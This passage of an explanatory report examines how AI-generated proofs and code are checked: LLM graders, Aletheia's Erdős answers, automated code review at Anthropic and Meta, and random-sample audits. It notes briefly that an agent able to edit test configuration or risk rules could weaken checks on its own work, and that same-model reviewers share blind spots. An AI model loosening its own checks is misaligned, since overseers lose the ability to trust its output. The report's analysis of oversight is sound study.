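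3. An agent compares the two summaries and lists contradictions.
4. A grader uses all of this to mark the written proof and the code separately as correct, partial or having major issues.

To test the procedure, the team had Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna grade the 137 distinct submissions to the eight solved questions, both with and without it. The table pools the three models' results.

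| | Written proofs, model alone | Written proofs, with procedure | Code, model alone | Code, with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| False acceptances, as a share of all verdicts | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

For written proofs, the procedure mostly made the graders stricter. They accepted about 8% of the incorrect proofs, down from about 12%, but they also marked down 35.8% of the correct ones, up from 28.4%. A pass became slightly stronger evidence that a proof was correct, multiplying the odds by about 8 instead of 6, though overall agreement with the experts didn't improve.

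The gain on code is clearer, but the models alone agreed with the experts only 54.2% of the time. A grader that marked every piece of code "partial" would have agreed equally often.

The experts' verdicts are not a fully independent standard. Only one person judged each part of a submission. For every part except the Lean code, that person had also read summaries that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had produced by the same procedure, and paid special attention to the problems listed there. This could have brought the experts' verdicts closer to those of graders that used the procedure. Sorani and colleagues didn't test which of the procedure's steps made the difference.

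Written proofs were more often correct when the Lean code accompanying them was complete. Where the Lean files contained no `sorry` or unproved axiom, 49% of the written proofs were correct, compared with 11% where they contained either. Where the code only checked the formula numerically, the figure was 6%. Numerical agreement supports the formula, which the organisers already knew to be true, but not the argument for it. An entrant's credentials would have been a worse guide, since one person without higher mathematical education found a simpler proof than the organisers' own.

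### A sound proof of the wrong problem

Unlike Olympiad problems, research problems often have neither a precise statement nor a known solution, as Google DeepMind found with the 700 Erdős problems mentioned in the first section. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an agent called Aletheia on all of them for a week in December 2025. Its verifier, which reads ordinary language, passed 212 of the answers, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of those.

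| Verdict on the 200 answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for a misreading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős intended | 13 |

So 31.5% of the accepted answers were valid mathematics, and only 6.5% answered the intended question. Grayzel's unanimous judges did far better on Olympiad proofs, but a third of those proofs were good to begin with. A pass from Aletheia multiplied the odds that an answer was valid by at most about 4.6, and by that much only if Aletheia discarded no valid answers. That is in the range of the competition graders, and the low share of valid answers among those accepted is mostly due to how rare valid answers were in the first place.

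The 50 misreadings are a different kind of failure, because even a perfect judge of reasoning would have passed them. Many happened because a technical term had more than one accepted meaning and the agent hadn't been given the database's conventions. In Problem 75, Erdős had stated the question wrongly in his own paper, and the agent correctly solved the question as he wrote it.

Finding out whether somebody had already solved the problem, and whether the answer fitted the intended question, took even longer than checking the arguments. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled one problem, apparently without its authors noticing. The team's count of new solutions was once nine, but it fell as outside experts recognised old results. The revised study lists four new solutions and nine old ones, while *From Solvers to Research* lists five new ones.

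Experts can also disagree about whether a proof is complete. Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's original proof for Problem 1051. The fifth rejected it because an important step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without giving details, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Olympiad graders can use a marking scheme to decide how many points to deduct for a missing step, but researchers judge whether a step can be left out by what people in the field take for granted.

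A strict model can reject valid proofs because of those habits. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested an agent on 21 proofs from First Proof, a set of research questions whose answers had not been published. The agent had to expand every step and justify each outside theorem. It rejected all 10 invalid proofs but also 3 of the 11 valid ones. It rejected one of those three because the proof assumed that a certain kind of group can be written as matrices, which specialists take for granted but the general definition doesn't require.

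Models that judged whole proofs accepted about two of the ten invalid ones. A simpler method, which read one sentence at a time without the elaborate record-keeping, judged 18 of all 21 proofs correctly, the same number as Sun's agent. With so few proofs, the result doesn't show that the record-keeping is worth having.

The agent has reason to be cautious, because false premises are worded the same way as real conventions. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for First Proof questions. Each proof depended on an important claim that the model had not justified. One question asked whether a certain probability distribution from physics stays essentially the same kind of object when shifted. The model answered yes, starting from the claim that the distribution is equivalent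 to a simpler one, which it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory." That claim is false in three dimensions, but the rest of the proof follows correctly from it.

Eight proofs by a mid-range model can't show how common this error is. Checking the citations would not have caught it, because the sentence has no citation. A grader has to know the field well enough to recognise that this "fundamental result" is false and that the unstated assumption about matrices is fine.

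## Where do people still check, and how is that decided?

Most automatic checks sometimes accept wrong work, and people can't read everything agents produce, so an organisation has to decide which work a person will look at. Some software companies now decide this with written rules and risk scores, and Anthropic's Claude Code team has described its system stage by stage.

Claude writes about 90% of the Claude Code team's code. According to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks how many human approvals and comments each change gets and how long the change waits for them. It also tracks the rates of incidents and reverts (merged changes that someone later undoes). If those rates rise, the time people saved on review is going into repairs.

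### One change through the system

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to add an option to a command. Claude writes the code, then runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code). A second agent then reads the change in a fresh context. For most changes, Claude has found and fixed problems at least once before anyone asks a person to look.

When the engineer opens a pull request, the tests run on several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge. Several Claude agents search the change for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each reported bug, and the system ranks the remaining ones by severity. Voting can remove invented bugs, but it can't find a bug that every searching agent missed. A separate pass looks for security problems. An open finding from the bug search or the security pass also blocks the merge.

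A classifier, a model that sorts changes by risk, then determines whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Changes to some files always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists the files for billing, the automatic updater and test configuration. The test configuration matters because an agent that could edit it unsupervised could weaken the checks on its own work.

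The tests run again just before the merge, on the latest version of the code, because two changes that work separately can fail together. The new option goes out behind a flag, a setting that can turn it off. Anthropic's employees use it first, then people on the "latest" release, then people on the "stable" one. The author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble and can turn off the flag, repair the code or revert it.

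Automatic reviewers also need a limit, because they can always look for something else. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink the change.

### How the team removed people

In March 2026, the automatic reviewer read nearly every pull request at Anthropic, but approving them was "still a human call", according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Those figures suggest that the reviewer was useful and seldom invented bugs, but they don't show how many real bugs it missed.

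By July the team had stopped requiring human review for some outer parts of the product. Team member Cat Wu explained the process in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). At first people reviewed everything. When the automatic reviewer seemed to catch every issue in changes to certain files, people stopped reviewing those files. The most critical code still has named owners who approve every change. After an incident, the team adds the change that caused it to a test set, and later versions of the reviewer must do at least as well on that set as earlier versions did.

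This is a sensible way to build trust, but it depends on faults being discovered. A reviewer that catches "100%" of the issues in some files has caught all the known issues. A test set built from past incidents has the same limit.

Anthropic now sells a version of the approval stage, and its documentation, *Claude Approvals*, shows that a rule can easily require less than it seems to. A policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a project. The author of a change can count as one of them, so if a rule requires one person, nobody else may look at the change. If a rule requires no people, a bot's change can merge without anyone seeing it. Allowing Claude to approve a change doesn't by itself start a review, so Claude can approve code that nothing has reviewed.

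### What the revert figures show

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The obvious interpretation is that machines took over most of the work of reviewing the code and quality improved.

Even on that reading, the total number of reverts may have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share of merges that were reverted fell by exactly 40%, the team made 1.2 times as many reverts as before (2 × 0.6).

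Counting reverts also misses some faults. Somebody has to notice a fault first, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code. The team can then turn off a flag or repair the code instead. September's changes had been in use for only a few weeks when Wang published the figures, so some of their faults may not have surfaced yet.

A shift toward routine changes could also explain the fall. Suppose that in June a team merges 500 routine changes and reverts 1% of them, and merges 500 difficult ones and reverts 5%. That makes 30 reverts in 1,000 changes, or 3%. In September it merges 2,000 routine changes and 500 difficult ones, and the revert rate for each kind stays the same. That makes 45 reverts in 2,500 changes, or 1.8%. The overall revert rate has fallen by 40%, although the team handles neither kind of change any better.

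Something like this probably happened to a degree. Wu told Willison in July that Claude Tag, a recently launched agent that takes requests in the chat program Slack, landed 65% of the team's product pull requests. The team uses it for jobs such as fixing reported bugs and keeps the most complex work in Claude Code. Anthropic also released several stronger models over the summer, so the code may have been better before anyone reviewed it.

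The company is reporting on a product it sells, and it hasn't published an experiment that separates these causes. The figures do make a large rise in obvious breakage unlikely, since that would probably have shown up in the reverts.

For its main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, Anthropic (2026) reports an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day as of September. But the chart that Willison (2026) describes in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. The larger figure therefore looks like the busiest day, and a fairer estimate of the growth would be about sevenfold instead of twelvefold. Anthropic also moved to a new review system in those months, and changes in the new system may not be the same size as the old pull requests. Even 17,000 changes a day is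 far more than people could read closely.

### Claude reviewing Claude

The main objection to the system is that Claude writes most of the code and also does all the automatic reviewing. paddo argues that votes from copies of one model aren't independent, so five copies can share a blind spot. The experiments on second reviewers described earlier give this some support, but they don't establish how much using a different model as the reviewer helps.

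paddo's own logs contain 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had. In 45 of them the second model found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out. Another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. Twelve of the 29 serious cases came from a single pull request, and some code changed between the two reviews, so some of the bugs may have been introduced after the first. The logs also don't include a second Claude review of the same changes, which would be the most useful comparison. But a second model costs little to try, and the examples are bugs that a company would want to catch.

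Wang also defends the design more generally, arguing that it is better to ask what could go wrong and which check would catch it than whether a person read the code. In this view, each layer misses some problems, but few get through them all, and rollback deals with the rest. Tests and staged releases don't depend on Claude noticing a bug by reading, so the layers are more varied than a panel of identical reviewers. Rollback helps less with some faults, such as a leak of private files, where reverting the code would stop further leaks but wouldn't recover the files already read.

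### Risk scores at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of a similar system, RADAR, which has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Over the previous year, changes had roughly doubled in size and each developer was making 51% more of them. Reviewers were getting to a shrinking share of changes within a day.

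RADAR uses a trained model to predict how likely a change is to cause an incident in the live service. By default, a change that a person wrote qualifies only if it scores among the safest 5%. For some AI-written changes, the cutoff is the safest half, because these changes come from fixed procedures for narrow jobs, such as deleting unused code, and a procedure must have gone 60 days without causing an incident. A language model then reads the change. For the change to pass, the model must place every part of it in a safe category, such as formatting or added tests, and rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Changes that fail any stage go to a person.

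The changes that RADAR reviewed caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them at a third of the rate. Adams and colleagues say that this isn't a causal estimate. Selection alone could produce a large difference, as their description of the risk score shows. In one example, the score flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% of changes include the other 40%, so their incident rate is less than a thirteenth of the flagged group's, even before any review.

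A better test is whether people would have caught the faults that RADAR let through. Experts examined the incidents and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This is relevant evidence, although it is hard to judge after the fact what a reviewer would have caught.

Meta later loosened one cutoff from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half, and RADAR now approves about 60% of eligible changes. The published revert and incident rates cover all 535,000 changes together, so they can't show whether the looser cutoff let more faults through.

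Smaller companies have similar rules. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a system in which an AI reviewer can approve low-risk changes, while high-risk ones need review by a person other than the author. Changes to the rules that define "high-risk" also count as high-risk, so an agent can't loosen them without a person's approval. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes another system that approves routine changes and passes the rest to people.

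GitHub says the developer who presses "Merge" is still accountable for the code, whoever wrote it, but a developer can accept that responsibility without having read the change.

### Auditing a verifier with a random sample

Reverts and incidents reveal only the faults that cause trouble. To estimate how much of the accepted work is wrong, a company can have experts recheck a random sample of it. If a share e of all accepted items is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all right is

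(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1% and n = 299, the chance of finding no errors is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. So if experts check 299 randomly chosen items and find no errors, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the accepted items are wrong. The 95% means that if the true error rate were 1% or more, experts would find no errors in a sample of this size less than one time in twenty.

The required sample hardly depends on the amount of work being checked. If each check took 50 minutes, about what the human reviewers compared with CriticGPT needed for a short piece of code, 299 checks would take about 250 hours, while checking 30,000 items would take 25,000 hours.

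The guarantee is modest, since a 1% bound on 30,000 items allows up to 300 wrong ones. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 checks without an error. A plan that allows for one error needs 473 checks in total to support the 1% bound. The experts should choose their plan before they start, because otherwise they could keep extending the sample until it gave the answer they wanted.

The calculation fails if the sample isn't random. Suppose that 90% of the accepted changes are short and all correct, while a fifth of the long ones are wrong, so 2% of all the changes are wrong. Experts who check only short changes, because those are quicker to check, will never find an error, however many they check. If they check only the changes that users complained about, their estimate of the error rate will be too high.

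It also fails if the experts miss errors. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 299 supports a bound of 2% instead of 1%, and they would need 598 checks to get back to 1%. If they never recognise some kind of error, no sample is large enough. A company can estimate how many errors its experts miss by adding items with known faults to the sample. The experts should also judge each item before seeing the verifier's reasons, which can sway them, as may have happened with the Universal Verifier.

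For a system with risk tiers, the most important sample comes from the changes that no person approved. The result applies only to the period sampled, and a new model or a looser cutoff requires a new sample. A separate sample of rejected work would show how often the verifier rejects good work.

### Saving experts' time on research proofs

Unless a proof in research mathematics is written in Lean, a person usually still reads everything that a verifier passes, so the verifier's main job is to remove wrong answers without losing the rare correct ones. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore cap the share of correct solutions that the verifier may reject, for example at 5%, and try to reject as many wrong ones as possible within that limit.

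In the notation of the first section, where p is the share of solutions that are right and a and f are the shares of right and wrong ones that pass, the number of solutions an expert must read for each right one found is

1 + (1 − p)f / (pa)

If a generator is right 2% of the time, an expert using the earlier verifier (a = 0.9 and f = 0.1) reads about 6.4 accepted solutions for each right one. Halving f reduces this to about 3.7. False acceptances matter more when code is merged without human review.

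Nie and colleagues' method, OSVerify, separates finding errors from confirming them. One model reads the whole solution, then its halves, then its quarters, and lists possible errors. In a second call, a model judges whether each suspected error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system repeats this judgment 16 times for each suspected error and rejects the solution if the model rates any one error as serious enough times. This resembles the fault-checking in DeepSeekMath-V2, but with an explicit limit on false rejections.

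The table shows the share of wrong solutions that would still reach an expert when the verifier rejects at most 5% of right ones. All verifiers use gpt-oss-120b, an older open model that the researchers chose to simulate cases where problems are beyond a model's ability. "Voting" means the model judges the whole solution 16 times.

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained error checker |
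|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (undergraduate competition) | 61.6% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 30.8% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 64.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |

The improvement is large, but checking research proofs still takes a lot of expert time. If 2% of the solutions were right, an expert using the trained verifier would read about 20 for each right one. The researchers also chose the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they used for the results, so on new problems, a verifier could reject more right solutions or pass more wrong ones.

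Nie and colleagues used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 mathematics papers from OpenAI. It found mistakes in every paper, which experts confirmed, although the main conclusions survived correction. OSVerify also checked the work of a system that proved three open conjectures in the Langlands program, which connects number theory with other areas of mathematics. Experts confirmed those proofs too. These case studies show that the method can find errors that matter to specialists, but not how often it misses them.

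### When nobody reads the work

Besides finding faults, code review builds shared understanding across a team, according to Wang. Beck's *party of one for code review* also lists sharing knowledge among the traditional reasons for it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. The headline is a stronger claim, since people might lack such a model and still need one.

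The team has a reasonable case. Even before agents arrived, one person could seldom keep all of a large project's code in mind. Human review also often fell short, and Beck recalls reviewers who skimmed changes and approved them as a formality. For more complex changes, members of the Claude Code team sometimes make a document that explains the change, which may teach reviewers more than a quick look at the code would.

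By contrast, jbohnslav argues in *code review in the age of agents* that somebody on the team needs a mental model of the code, because Claude Code will sometimes be unavailable and people will sometimes have to fix bugs themselves. A team might not discover that it has lost the ability to fix bugs until it has to fix one without Claude Code.

Greiler points out in *From Peer Review to Self-Review* that if the only person who judges a change is the one who directed the agent, that person's misunderstanding can go unnoticed even when the tools work. In the free-shipping example, an engineer who also took "$50" to mean the price before discounts would find nothing wrong with the code or its test, but a colleague might. The Claude Code team aims to have at most one person check a change, and that person can be its author, so many changes would go without a colleague's check.

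In mathematics, the argument is about what the work is for. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which accepts that AI can now solve major problems. The medallists object that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. More reliable checking doesn't address this objection, because the medallists don't dispute that the proofs are correct.

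A correct proof is useful even if nobody understands it. Other mathematicians can rely on the theorem, stop looking for a counterexample and try to find a proof that explains it. The Riemann hypothesis now has a Lean proof that nobody yet understands. But the company that releases a proof may get the reward for solving the problem first, while others do the slower work of understanding it. Nie and colleagues cite a similar warning from the mathematician Henry Cohn, that people who release AI-generated solutions without verifying them can shift substantial work onto other researchers.

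Software users mostly care whether the program works, so a team can understand less of the code if its tests are good and its mistakes are easy to undo. Mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere. The mistakes in OpenAI's 11 papers didn't overturn the main results, but they could have misled anyone who tried to learn from the arguments.
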